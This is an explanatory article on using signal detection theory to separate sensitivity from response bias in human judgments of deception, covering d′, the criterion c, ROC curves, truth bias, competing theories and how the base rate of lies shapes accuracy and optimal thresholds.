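# Sensitivity and Response Bias in Judgments of Deception

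## The two quantities behind a lie–truth judgment

Judgments of deception are decisions about whether a message is a lie. Jurors and police officers make them as part of their duties, and nearly everyone makes them in conversation. People can make mistakes in two ways. They may be so poor at telling lies from truths that their answers have little to do with which is which. Or they may notice a difference but still judge badly because they say "lie" far too readily or hardly ever. Psychologists call the ability to tell lies from truths sensitivity, or discrimination, and they call a tendency to give one answer, whatever the message, response bias.

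Signal detection theory is the standard method for measuring sensitivity and response bias separately. It grew out of Gustav Fechner's 1860 work on sensation. The same weight feels slightly different each time a person lifts it, and Fechner saw that mistakes in comparing two weights therefore give information about how far apart the sensations are. Statisticians and perception researchers turned this idea into a theory of yes-or-no decisions in the early 1950s, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. The classic account of the theory is David Green and John Swets's 1966 book, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*. By the end of the century, the theory had spread well beyond perception. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists lie detection among its uses, along with medical diagnosis and jury verdicts.

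Confusing the two quantities can lead to the wrong remedy. Factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in response bias, so remedies aimed at failing discrimination would not work. A police force that wants better lie detection likewise has to choose between training officers to distinguish lies from truths more accurately and changing how readily they call a statement a lie. An engineer who uses a language model to judge whether people or other AI systems are honest faces the same choice.

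### The experiment and its four outcomes

Most of the evidence on human judges comes from experiments in which some people, the senders, tell lies and truths, and others, the judges, watch or listen and decide whether each message was a lie or the truth. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, gathered 206 reports of such experiments, with 24,483 judges. In the typical study, about 41 judges each assessed 16 messages, each from a different stranger and 52 seconds long. The judges had no polygraph or special training. For 343 of the 384 groups of judges, exactly half of the messages were lies, so random guessing would have an expected score of 50%. The average judge scored 54%, which is hard to interpret without knowing which kinds of errors the judges made.

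Each answer falls into one of four cells. The names below follow *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis* (Zloteanu and Vuorre, 2024), which treats the lie as the signal the judge is trying to detect.

| | Judge answers "lie" | Judge answers "truth" |
|---|---|---|
| Message is a lie | Hit | Miss |
| Message is a truth | False alarm | Correct rejection |

Two rates, together with the number of messages, summarize this table. The hit rate, H, is the share of lies that the judge calls lies, and the miss rate is the remaining share of lies. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of truths that the judge calls lies, and the remaining truths are correct rejections. Neither rate means much alone. A judge who calls every message a lie has a hit rate of 100%, but her false-alarm rate is also 100%, so she has detected nothing. Medicine and machine learning call the hit rate "sensitivity", which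 is unfortunate because a judge can raise her hit rate just by saying "lie" more often, without getting better at telling lies from truths.

### Evidence, threshold and the two measures

The theory assumes that every message leaves the judge with an impression of deceit, called evidence. Only the judge has access to it, and the theory doesn't specify its source, which might be hesitation, an implausible detail or a face she dislikes. The strength of the evidence varies from message to message, and even the same message may strike the same judge differently on another day. If she can tell lies from truths at all, lies give her stronger evidence on average. Plotted along one line, the evidence from truths forms a bell curve, and the evidence from lies forms another somewhat to its right. The curves overlap because many truths seem more deceptive than many lies.

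The judge says "lie" when the evidence exceeds a threshold and "truth" otherwise. The hit rate is the share of the lie curve to the right of the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the truth curve to the right of it. A judge who moves her threshold to the right makes fewer false accusations but misses more lies, and moving it to the left does the opposite. Both rates can improve together only if the two curves overlap less.

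The calculation needs the function z, which converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A proportion p of the area under the curve lies to the left of z(p), so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The inverse function, Φ, converts a position back into a proportion.

Suppose that both curves are normal with the same spread, and take that spread as the unit of measurement. Put the truth curve at mean 0, the lie curve at mean d′ (read "d-prime") and the threshold at t. The share of truths above the threshold is F = Φ(−t), and the share of lies above it is H = Φ(d′ − t). Taking z of both sides gives z(F) = −t and z(H) = d′ − t. Subtracting one from the other removes the threshold:

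d′ = z(H) − z(F)

This is the measure of discrimination: the distance between the two curves in standard deviations. It is 0 when the judge cannot tell lies from truths and grows as the curves separate. Adding the two z values instead, and taking minus half of the sum, gives t − d′/2, which is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the curves:

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The criterion, c, measures response bias. At c = 0 the judge leans neither way. When lies are the signal, a positive c means the judge needs strong evidence to say "lie" and so leans towards "truth", while a negative c means she leans towards "lie". Truth bias, the tendency to judge messages truthful whether or not they are, appears as a positive c. Some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula for c, so the sign convention needs checking in each publication.

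Stanislaw and Todorov illustrate the scheme with curves two standard deviations apart and a threshold at 0.5. That threshold leaves 93.32% of the signal curve and 30.85% of the noise curve to its right. The corresponding z values are 1.5 and −0.5, so d′ is 2.0, the distance between the curves, and c is −0.5. Earlier researchers often measured bias with β, the height of the signal curve at the threshold divided by the height of the noise curve at the same point. Many researchers now prefer c, partly because a change in d′ alters β but does not affect c.

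Matti Vuorre and Mircea Zloteanu do the same calculations on deception data in a notebook that accompanies their tutorial, *A tutorial for deception detection analysis* (2023). The data are synthetic, modelled on an experiment in which each judge watched videos of 20 lies and 20 truths. Three of the 106 judges illustrate what the two measures capture (the percentages are calculated from the counts).

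| Judge | Hits (of 20) | False alarms (of 20) | Correct | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p003 | 10 | 13 | 42.5% | −0.39 | −0.19 |
| p004 | 9 | 2 | 67.5% | 1.16 | 0.70 |
| p005 | 6 | 6 | 50.0% | 0.00 | 0.52 |

Judge p003 caught the most lies of the three but showed no discrimination, since she accused honest senders even more often than liars. A slightly negative d′ like hers usually reflects chance. Judge p004 caught one fewer lie but made only two false accusations. Judge p005 labeled lies and truths as lies equally often. Her positive c reflects a reluctance to accuse anyone, whether or not they were lying.

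The formulas for d′ and c are the same whatever the signal is. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses them to study when language models take action. A hit there is acting when the model should act, and a false alarm is acting when it should not.

### The ROC curve and the area under it

A judge with a given d′ could adopt any threshold, and each would produce a different pair of hit and false-alarm rates. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold gives a curve called the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC. It runs from the bottom left corner, where she never says "lie", to the top right, where she always does. For a judge with no discrimination, the curve is a straight diagonal along which the two rates are equal. The better a judge's discrimination, the further the curve bows towards the top left corner, where she would catch every lie and accuse no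 honest sender. The pair of rates she actually produces is her operating point, and c determines where it falls on the curve set by her d′.

The area under the curve (AUC) summarises the whole curve in one number, which is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect discrimination. If a judge sees pairs of one lie and one truth side by side and has to say which is the lie, AUC is the share of pairs she gets right, as long as she favours neither position. She needs no threshold because she only compares two impressions and picks the stronger.

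That reading yields the link with d′. The judge picks correctly when the evidence from the lie exceeds the evidence from the truth. With equal-variance normal curves the difference between two independent draws has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, since the two variances of 1 add up to 2. The chance that the difference is positive is therefore

AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

Researchers also use the relation in reverse. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how well language models tell AI-written texts from human ones, calculates d′ from the AUC of the models' graded preferences and c from their hit and false-alarm rates at a fixed threshold. Calculating c separately makes sense because AUC does not indicate where on the curve a judge operates.

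### Two judges with the same score

Two judges each assess a set of messages, half of which are lies. Judge A has a d′ of 0.40 and a neutral threshold (c = 0). Judge B has a d′ of 2.0, five times as large, but her threshold is c = 2.0, so she says "lie" only when the evidence is very strong.

Their rates follow from the definitions, since z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c. For judge A the z values are 0.2 and −0.2, which give a hit rate of 57.9% and a false-alarm rate of 42.1%. For judge B they are −1 and −3, which give a hit rate of 15.9% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. With equal numbers of lies and truths, the share of correct answers is the average of the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate:

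proportion correct = ½ [H + (1 − F)]

Judge A's score is (57.9 + 57.9)/2, or 57.9%. Judge B's is (15.9 + 99.9)/2, also 57.9%. But judge A's AUC is 0.61 and judge B's is 0.92. Shown a lie and a truth together, judge B would pick out the lie in 92% of pairs. An experimenter who looked only at the scores would miss this difference and conclude that the two judges are equally poor at detecting lies.

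The table also shows what judge B would have scored with the same discrimination but different thresholds. The last column is the product of the two rates of correct judgment, H × (1 − F).

| Judge | d′ | c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Correct | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0 | 57.9% | 42.1% | 57.9% | 0.34 |
| B | 2.0 | −1 | 97.7% | 50.0% | 73.9% | 0.49 |
| B | 2.0 | 0 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 84.1% | 0.71 |
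| B | 2.0 | 1 | 50.0% | 2.3% | 73.9% | 0.49 |
| B | 2.0 | 2 | 15.9% | 0.1% | 57.9% | 0.16 |

Judge B's score ranges from 58% to 84%, although her ability to tell lies from truths does not change. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the same problem in a memory test. Two participants both have a d′ of 2.0 but score 84% and 74%, so a researcher who relies on the percentages would wrongly conclude that one has the better memory.

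Balanced accuracy, the average of the correct rates on lies and on truths, is a common refinement of percentage correct. When lies are rare, a judge who answers "truth" to everything scores a high percentage correct, but her balanced accuracy is 50%. When half the messages are lies, however, the two scores are equal, so balanced accuracy cannot separate judge A from judge B either. (Bond and DePaulo use "percentage correct" to mean balanced accuracy, whatever the share of lies.) On the ROC plot, balanced accuracy equals the area beneath the straight lines that join a judge's operating point to the bottom left and top right corners. For a judge near the middle of her curve, these lines enclose most of the area under the curve. Judge B's operating point is close to the bottom left corner, so her balanced accuracy is only 0.58, although the area under her full curve is 0.92.

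Multiplying the two correct rates penalises lopsided performance more heavily, which makes the comparison more misleading here. Judge A scores 0.34 and judge B scores 0.16, although B is the better discriminator. If B's threshold were moved to the middle, her product would rise to 0.71. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate is no better than using percentage correct, because with equal numbers of lies and truths the difference is the same score on another scale.

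Doubling the z value of a percentage correct gives d′, but only for a judge with a neutral threshold. The calculation correctly gives 0.40 for judge A. It also gives 0.40 for judge B, but this is wrong because B's threshold is not neutral.

Percentage correct is still useful. It shows how many mistakes a judge made on a particular set of messages, and people affected by those mistakes may care about that more than about d′. Judge B currently misses 84% of lies. Percentage correct does not show whether she needs better evidence or a lower threshold for calling a message a lie, but she clearly needs a lower threshold.

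### Rates of zero and one

The formula for d′ gives no finite value when a judge makes no false alarms or catches every lie, because z(0) is minus infinity and z(1) is plus infinity. This happens often when judges see few messages. A judge in the typical experiment sees 8 lies and 8 truths. If she catches 5 of the lies and accuses none of the honest senders, her hit rate is 0.625 and her false-alarm rate is 0, so d′ is infinite.

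Stanislaw and Todorov describe two widely used corrections. The first replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5/n and a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of lies or truths on which the rate is based. This raises the false-alarm rate from 0 to 0.0625 and gives a d′ of 1.85. The second, the log-linear correction, adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and adds 1 to the number of lies and to the number of truths. The rates become 5.5/9 and 0.5/9, and d′ is 1.88. The first correction is more common, but Stanislaw and Todorov note that it gives biased estimates and may work less well than the log-linear correction. Advocates of the log-linear correction apply it to every judge, including those without extreme rates.

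The two results agree here, but that is little reason to trust either, because a single answer moves the estimate by about half a standard deviation. One false alarm instead of none would have lowered d′ to 1.47 without correction, or to 1.25 with the log-linear correction.

Judge B fares even worse. If she judges 8 lies and 8 truths, her most likely result is one hit and no false alarms, with a probability of about 37%. Her true d′ is 2.0, but from this result the replacement rule gives an estimate of 0.38 and the log-linear correction gives 0.63. In another quarter of such experiments, she would answer "truth" to all 16 messages, and most researchers would record a d′ of 0. So although d′ does not depend on the threshold in theory, an extreme threshold combined with a short test can hide good discrimination almost completely, and no correction can recover information missing from the judge's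 answers.

The obvious way to avoid extreme rates is to give each judge more messages. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science argues that when many participants produce extreme rates, the procedure is at fault, not d′. If the data have already been collected, researchers can pool several judges' answers before computing the rates, provided the judges have similar thresholds and discrimination. Zloteanu and Vuorre recommend fitting a single regression model, a generalized linear mixed model, to all the individual answers. The model estimates d′ and c for all judges at once and pulls the estimates for judges with few answers towards the rest of the group, so researchers don't have to adjust zeros by hand. It still relies on an assumption about the shape of the evidence distributions that a yes-or-no experiment cannot test.

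### When lies vary more than truths

The value of d′ is independent of the threshold only if both curves are normal and equally wide. Lies might well vary more than truths, because some could be obvious while others are as believable as an honest account.

Let the evidence for truths have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the evidence for lies have mean 1 and standard deviation 1.5. A judge with her threshold at 0.5 has a hit rate of 63.1% and a false-alarm rate of 30.9%. The z values are 0.33 and −0.5, so d′ is 0.83. If she adopts a stricter threshold of 1.5, the rates fall to 36.9% and 6.7%, the z values fall to −0.33 and −1.5, and d′ rises to 1.17. Her ability to discriminate has not changed, and her AUC is 0.71 at both thresholds. The equal-variance formula would convert the two values of d′ into AUCs of 0.72 and 0.80.

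The algebra shows where the drift comes from. If lies have mean μ and standard deviation σ, then z(H) = (μ − t)/σ while z(F) is still −t, so that

z(H) − z(F) = μ/σ + t (1 − 1/σ)

d′ is independent of the threshold t only when σ = 1. With σ = 1.5, d′ rises by 1/3 for each unit increase in t. If lies vary more than truths, a judge who is reluctant to say "lie" will therefore seem more discriminating than an equally able judge who says it readily. If truths vary more, the reverse is true.

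*Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* (Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau, 2026) measured the size of this effect in 11 data sets on visual detection, in which people reported whether a faint pattern or letter was present. The evidence varied about one and a half times as much when the target was there as when it was not. The usual d′ averaged 1.85. Estimates of d_a, a version that allows for the unequal spread, averaged 1.43 from confidence ratings and 1.36 from response times. The gap was wider for people with stricter thresholds, as the algebra predicts. d_a is the distance between the means divided by the root mean square of the two standard deviations, √((1 + σ²)/2). In the example above, it is 0.78 at every threshold. Adva Levi, a psychologist at Tel-Aviv University, also recommends a version of d_a, after simulations of memory experiments in which common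 measures computed from yes-or-no answers mixed sensitivity with bias.

It is uncertain whether lie–truth judgments behave like visual detection. Miyoshi and colleagues note that equal variance is a safer assumption when people choose between two distinct patterns, such as upward and downward motion, than when they report whether something is present. A lie–truth judgment resembles both tasks. A truth is a full message, unlike a detection trial with no stimulus, but judges may still be looking for signs of deceit that are either present or absent.

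Testing the equal-variance model requires several pairs of hit and false-alarm rates from the same judge, because the model can fit any single pair exactly. An experimenter could get these pairs by moving the judge's threshold, for instance by changing the rewards for each kind of answer or the announced share of lies. *Represented but misread* tests the theory this way by stating in the prompt that 20, 50 or 80% of the texts are AI-written, which should shift c and leave d′ unchanged.

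Asking for confidence takes less work. Instead of answering "lie" or "truth", the judge uses a six-step scale from "definitely true" to "definitely a lie". The experimenter first counts only the most confident accusations as "lie" answers and computes a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. She then includes the next step of the scale and recomputes both rates, and so on. Six steps yield five pairs of rates, one for each threshold. For the judge in the example, with thresholds half a unit apart, the results would be as follows.

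| Answers counted as "lie" | Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely a lie | 1.5 | 36.9% | 6.7% | 1.17 |
| … and probably a lie | 1.0 | 50.0% | 15.9% | 1.00 |
| … and perhaps a lie | 0.5 | 63.1% | 30.9% | 0.83 |
| … and perhaps true | 0.0 | 74.8% | 50.0% | 0.67 |
| … and probably true | −0.5 | 84.1% | 69.1% | 0.50 |

Under equal variance the last column would be constant, but here it falls by more than half from top to bottom. The usual test is to plot z(H) against z(F). If the distributions for lies and truths are both normal, the points fall on a straight line whose slope is the standard deviation of the truths divided by that of the lies. A slope of 1 supports equal variance, but this judge's slope is 0.67. The line also gives the area under the ROC curve, Φ(intercept / √(1 + slope²)), which is 0.71 for her. Joining the five ROC points with straight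 lines and measuring the area beneath them doesn't assume normality, but the estimate is slightly low, at 0.705 compared with 0.710.

Language models can fail the same test. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) treated three small models as observers of their own answers to factual questions. The signal was a correct answer, and the evidence was the probability the model assigned to its answer. The slopes were below 1 in all 42 conditions; on one set of trivia questions, at a standard setting, they were 0.57, 0.63 and 0.78. The models were not judging deception, but these results are a reason to check the slope before trusting a d′ computed from a model's yes-or-no answers.

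Using confidence ratings also requires assuming that a judge's confidence reflects the same evidence as her answer. Miyoshi and colleagues point out that ratings often carry less information than the theory predicts, which may explain part of the difference they found between d′ and d_a. Even so, researchers can test the equal-variance assumption with ratings, but not with yes-or-no answers alone. In 277 of the 384 groups of judges that Bond and DePaulo reviewed, the judges classified messages only as lies or truths, so the assumption remains untested in most of the research on human lie detection.

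## Truth bias, the criterion and the base rate of lies

Most people who judge lies and truths in experiments show truth bias, but psychologists use the term loosely. Some mean the percentage of messages that a judge calls true, and others mean her criterion, c. Others mean something that might explain her answers, such as a belief that people are mostly honest or a reluctance to accuse anyone. A judge can show truth bias in one of these senses but not in another. Whether a lean towards "truth" is a mistake depends partly on the base rate, the share of the messages that are lies.

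### Four things called bias

Timothy Levine, a communication researcher who has studied lying for more than 30 years, defines truth bias in *Deception and Deception Detection* as the percentage of messages that people judge honest. He reports that it has always exceeded 50% in his own research.

The percentage depends on more than the judge's threshold. If p is the base rate, a share pH of all messages are lies that she calls lies, and a share (1 − p)F are truths that she calls lies. What remains is

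share of "truth" answers = 1 − pH − (1 − p)F

Two hypothetical judges both have c = 0.5, a clear lean towards "truth". The weaker judge has a d′ of 0.4, which gives her a hit rate of 38.2% and a false-alarm rate of 24.2%. The stronger judge has a d′ of 2.0, which gives her rates of 69.1% and 6.7%.

| Share of lies | "Truth" answers, weaker judge | "Truth" answers, stronger judge |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74.4% | 87.1% |
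| 50% | 68.8% | 62.1% |
| 90% | 63.2% | 37.1% |

The stronger judge's percentage of "truth" answers makes her look very trusting when lies are rare and suspicious when they are common, although her threshold never moves. Even a judge with no bias (d′ = 2.0, c = 0) would answer "truth" to 77% of messages if a tenth were lies, because most of the messages are true and she usually recognizes them.

The criterion avoids this problem, but its sign causes confusion. Wright, Berry and Bird (2013), in *Deceptively simple … The "deception-general" ability*, recommend d′ and c over percentages and compute c with the formula given earlier, but describe a negative c as a truth bias. This does not fit their data, in which the average c was negative (−0.086) but judges called only 46.7% of statements true. *The Connection Between Deception Detection and Financial Exploitation*, which uses the same formula,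 correctly treats positive scores as truth bias.

Neither the percentage nor c shows why a judge leans one way. She may expect few lies, or she may expect many and still hate to accuse people, so researchers have to ask her what she expects. Bertram, Lalot and colleagues (2025) did so in *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?*, which reports three studies with 679 participants. On average, participants expected between 37% and 41% of people to lie to them in any given interaction. They later judged statements that a separate group had found about as easy to doubt as to believe, such as a claim that alcohol lowers core body temperature. In the first two studies, those who expected more lying were no less likely to answer "true". Trusting people were no more likely to answer "true" than distrustful ones in any of the studies, even when participants played jurors assessing witnesses.

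These participants read short texts and did not observe real liars, so the result may not apply to judgments of speakers. Bertram and colleagues also cite earlier work in which trusting people did show more truth bias. Still, a high percentage of "truth" answers is poor evidence that a judge believes people are honest.

### A default or an informed guess

The best-known explanation of truth bias is truth-default theory, which Levine set out in 14 propositions in *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)* (2014). Levine argues that people ordinarily take what they hear as honest, without considering whether the speaker is lying, until something makes them wonder. The trigger might be an obvious motive to lie, a shifty manner, a story that contradicts itself or the facts, or a warning from someone else. If the trigger is strong enough, they become suspicious and start looking for evidence. They conclude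 that the speaker is lying only if the evidence crosses a second, higher threshold. Otherwise they may remain suspicious for a while, but they eventually go back to believing the speaker.

Levine considers this default useful, because communication would be slow if people had to check every message and because most messages are honest. He cites a nationally representative survey of 1,000 people in the United States in which the most common number of lies reported for the previous 24 hours was zero. A few prolific liars told most of the lies. People who believe others are therefore usually right, though they are occasionally deceived.

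In a lie-detection experiment, the criterion c corresponds to the threshold for concluding that someone is lying. It doesn't capture the earlier step of becoming suspicious, because the experimenter has already raised the possibility of lying by asking "lie or truth?" Levine therefore expects people to believe others far more often outside the laboratory than in it. His evidence includes an experiment by David Clare, unpublished at the time, in which some participants listed their thoughts about true and false statements before anyone had mentioned honesty. Fewer than 5% mentioned honesty or deception. People don't write down every thought, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that they constantly check whether others are lying.

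In *ALIED*, short for "adaptive lie detector", the psychologist Chris Street (2015) argues that people make an informed guess when they have little to go on, rather than following a default. He distinguishes cues about the particular statement, such as its level of detail, from general knowledge about the context, such as how often salespeople lie. People rely on cues about the statement when these are good, and on context when they are weak, as they usually are. In daily life, context favours judging statements to be true. Where context favours "lie", the same process should bias people towards disbelief. Street points to police officers, who expect people to lie to them and tend to disbelieve them.

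Street supports the guessing account with an experiment he ran with Richardson. Judges favoured "truth" when they had to choose between "lie" and "truth", but less so when they could also answer "unsure". He also cites studies in which the context encouraged disbelief and people disbelieved statements as quickly as they believed them. If belief came automatically and doubt took extra work, disbelief should be slower, although Street concedes that Levine may not be committed to this prediction. He objects more broadly that Levine's list of triggers is open-ended. If anything that leads a person to say "lie" counts as a trigger, no observation could show that people sometimes say "lie" without a trigger.

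The adaptive account has difficulties too. Street describes a 2013 experiment by Bond and colleagues in which people who knew a speaker's incentives could tell lies from truths almost perfectly. When they also had the speaker's behaviour to go on, their accuracy fell to just under 80%, so they did not simply rely on the best cue they had. Street replies that his account covers the trade-off between context and cues about the statement, whereas incentives and behaviour are both cues about the statement. His account also leaves open how people combine several pieces of context. Peebles and Street (2024), in *Combining individuating and context-general cues in lie detection*, add that no existing account explains how people use memory to reach a judgment.

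Levine and Street (2024) later compared their positions in *Lie–truth judgments* and concluded that the two theories predict much of the same behavior but describe different processes. In Street's account, people weigh all the information by how diagnostic it seems, and they reach "lie" and "truth" in the same way. In Levine's account, only a "lie" judgment needs a trigger. The criterion, c, cannot show which account is right, because both allow it to be positive in ordinary settings and lower when something in the situation suggests lying.

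### Why judges do better on truths than on lies

Judges in most experiments get more truths right than lies. Levine calls this the veracity effect and credits the idea to Hee Sun Park, then a master's student at the University of Hawaii. It follows directly from a positive criterion. Under the equal-variance model, the two rates of correct answers are

accuracy on truths = 1 − F = Φ(d′/2 + c)

accuracy on lies = H = Φ(d′/2 − c)

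Since Φ increases with the number in the brackets, accuracy is higher on truths than on lies whenever c is above zero, whatever the judge's d′. The two accuracies are equal when c is zero, and accuracy is higher on lies when c is negative. This last pattern occurred in the experiment by Wright and colleagues, where 51 people in small groups took turns giving true or false opinions and judging one another, with a £50 prize for the most accurate judge. They correctly identified 57.1% of the lies and 51.1% of the truths.

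Accuracy on lies falls below 50% when c is greater than d′/2. Bond and DePaulo's review found average accuracy of 61.3% on truths and 47.6% on lies, which converts directly to a d′ of about 0.23 and a c of about 0.17. When discrimination is this weak, a slight lean towards "truth" is enough to bring accuracy on lies below 50%, so the low score need not mean that liars are especially convincing. A judge with a d′ of 2 would need a c above 1 to do as badly.

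When half of the messages are lies, a simpler relation holds, and it requires no assumption about bell curves. Let T be the share of "truth" answers, which is then the average of 1 − F and 1 − H. Rearranging gives

(1 − F) − H = 2T − 1

The left side is the veracity effect. *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* gives the average T in Bond and DePaulo's review as about 57%, which implies a veracity effect of about 14 percentage points, and the observed effect matches. When half the statements in an experiment are lies, the veracity effect and truth bias are the same fact expressed in different units, although researchers sometimes present the effect as a consequence of truth bias or as evidence for it.

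### How accuracy changes with the share of lies

A judge who does better on truths will score higher when more of the messages are true. In 2001 Park and Levine expressed this as a formula, the Park–Levine probability model, in which overall accuracy is a weighted sum:

accuracy = (1 − p)(1 − F) + pH

If people correctly judge 61.3% of truths and 47.6% of lies, their overall accuracy is 59.9% when 10% of the messages are lies, 54.5% when 50% are, and 49.0% when 90% are. Accuracy rises linearly with the share of truths, and the slope is the veracity effect, the difference between accuracy on truths and accuracy on lies.

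The formula is true by arithmetic, because every judge's overall score is the weighted sum of her scores on truths and on lies. An experiment can test whether those two scores stay the same when the proportion of lies changes. They should if judges keep the same threshold, perhaps because nobody has told them the proportion and they cannot work it out for themselves. If judges notice that lies are common and start to say "lie" more readily, a plot of accuracy against the proportion of lies will no longer be a straight line.

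In 2006 Levine, Kim, Park and Hughes formally tested the model and found that accuracy was a predictable linear function of the base rate. The judges' thresholds evidently did not shift enough to make the prediction fail. Levine, Clare and colleagues then tested the model in live interaction in *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy* (2014), which reported three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 participants. Accuracy again varied linearly with the base rate, whether the judges took part in the interaction or only watched, and the average correlation was 0.61.

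The model's critics expect live interaction to make a difference. Interpersonal deception theory, which the communication researcher Judee Burgoon defends, holds that people are sensitive to whether a speaker is lying. *Base Rates, Deception Detection, and Deception Theory*, a reply to Burgoon, argues that truth bias makes people insensitive to deception and that base rates therefore affect accuracy.

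That argument confuses bias with discrimination. The stronger judge in the table above, with a d′ of 2 and a c of 0.5, gets 93.3% of truths and 69.1% of lies right. Her accuracy falls from 90.9% when a tenth of the messages are lies to 71.6% when nine tenths are, a steeper drop than the one calculated from Bond and DePaulo's averages. A judge who is very sensitive to deception can therefore still show a large base-rate effect. The straight line in the experiments is evidence that judges had a positive and fairly stable c, not that their d′ was low.

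Street predicts that the line will slope the other way if judges expect lies, and he suggests multiplying by −1 in the formula to allow for this. The formula does not need this change, because when c is negative, accuracy on lies exceeds accuracy on truths, and the weighted sum already rises with the share of lies. With the rates that Wright and colleagues found, accuracy would be 51.7% if 10% of statements were lies and 56.5% if 90% were. It is unclear how readily a context of lying makes c negative, since Street notes that making judges suspicious sometimes only weakens their truth bias.

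### Where the threshold should be

A tendency to answer "truth" is an error only if a different threshold would have served the judge better. The best threshold depends on how common lies are, how serious each kind of mistake is, and how well the judge can tell lies from truths.

Suppose that a message gives her evidence of strength x, measured from the mean of the truth curve. At that point the height of the lie curve divided by the height of the truth curve is exp(d′x − d′²/2). This ratio indicates how strongly the evidence favours a lie. To minimise the expected cost of her mistakes, the judge should say "lie" when the ratio exceeds

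β = [(1 − p)/p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

The first factor is the odds that a message is true before she has heard it. Setting the two expressions equal and taking logarithms gives a threshold of x = ln(β)/d′ + d′/2. Subtracting the midpoint, d′/2, gives the best criterion:

c = ln(β)/d′

A belief that people are honest and a reluctance to accuse are multiplied together in β, so different combinations of the two can give the same value. A judge who expects nine truths for every lie and minds both mistakes equally has a β of 9. So does a judge who expects as many lies as truths but considers a false accusation nine times as bad as a missed lie. If the two judges discriminate equally well, they should use the same threshold, and nobody could tell from their answers which was which.

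If one message in ten is a lie and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a judge with a d′ of 2 should set c at 1.1, which is the logarithm of 9 (about 2.2) divided by d′. For a judge with a d′ of 0.24, the average that Wright and colleagues measured, the best c is 9.2. Her evidence is almost never strong enough to outweigh odds of nine to one, so almost any accusation she made would be more likely false than true. She does best by answering "truth" every time, which makes her right 90% of the time. The judge with a d′ of 2 is right 93% of the time and catches 46% of the lies.

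The next table gives the best criterion for each judge at several base rates, and the share of lies each judge would catch, again assuming that both kinds of error are equally bad.

| Share of lies | Best c, d′ = 2 | Lies caught | Best c, d′ = 0.24 | Lies caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 46% | 9.2 | practically none |
| 25% | 0.5 | 67% | 4.6 | practically none |
| 40% | 0.2 | 79% | 1.7 | 6% |
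| 50% | 0 | 84% | 0 | 55% |

The stronger judge adjusts gradually as the base rate of lies rises. The weaker judge should accuse almost nobody when the base rate is 40%, about half of all senders when it is 50%, and nearly everyone when it is 60%. This illustrates the core of Street's account, that judges should rely more on context the less informative the evidence is.

A fraud investigator gains nothing from being right 90% of the time if she never catches a lie. If missing a lie is nine times as bad for her as making a false accusation, this cancels the nine-to-one odds that a statement is true, so the optimal β falls to 1 and the optimal c is zero at any level of discrimination.

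### Experiments in which half the messages are lies

Levine argues that earlier theorists were wrong to treat truth bias as flawed judgment. Half of the messages in most experiments are lies, but far fewer are in ordinary life, where a readiness to believe makes people more accurate. Judges in experiments usually don't know the proportion, and Wright and colleagues deliberately avoided drawing attention to it. On this view, truth bias looks like a fault in experiments because they lack the conditions that make it sensible.

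The objection is correct about the standard of comparison. When both kinds of error are equally bad and half the messages are lies, the best c is zero, so any lean towards "truth" lowers the expected score. If a tenth of the messages were lies, the same lean would be too small. An experimenter can measure a judge's c correctly with any mix of truths and lies, but whether that c is an error depends on the mix.

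It is much less clear that judges in experiments are applying a habit that works well in everyday life. If they expected one lie in ten and set the best threshold for their weak discrimination, they would call every message true. In Bond and DePaulo's review, they called about 43% of messages lies. A d′ of 0.23 and a c of 0.17 imply a β of 1.04, which is the best value for a judge who expects 49% of messages to be lies, if both kinds of error are equally serious.

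Overconfidence doesn't explain the gap. A judge who expected one lie in ten and wrongly believed that her d′ was 2 would set c at 1.1. With a true d′ of 0.23, she would then say "lie" to about 14% of the messages in an experiment where half were lies, which is a third of the observed rate. People's stated beliefs don't explain the gap either. The participants in the study by Bertram and colleagues expected around four people in ten to lie. Even they should have a c of at least 1.6 if they discriminated no better than the average judge and considered both mistakes equally bad.

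The average judge in these experiments is far too suspicious for ordinary life. If a tenth of the messages were lies, a judge with the same d′ and a neutral threshold would score 54.5%. The average judge's slight truth bias would raise that to 59.9%, but believing every message would raise it to 90%. Levine's claim that believing others improves accuracy holds for people who never ask themselves whether a speaker is lying. Judges in experiments get only a small part of that benefit.

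Levine's theory offers a plausible reason. People who know that they are in a lie-detection experiment have left the default state and may assume that many of the messages are lies. If so, they have adjusted almost completely to the laboratory, and the small truth bias that remains is left over from everyday habit. In *The Electrocortical Signature of Successful and Unsuccessful Deception*, participants playing detectives judged an informant face to face and were right about 59% of true statements and 53% of false ones, which corresponds to a c of only 0.08. The researchers stress that some truth bias remained even though the detectives knew they were facing someone who lied. Players in Wright and colleagues' experiment also knew that others would lie to them, and they had a slight bias towards judging statements as lies. Both results are close to the neutral threshold that suits an even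 mix of truths and lies, but two experiments are limited evidence.

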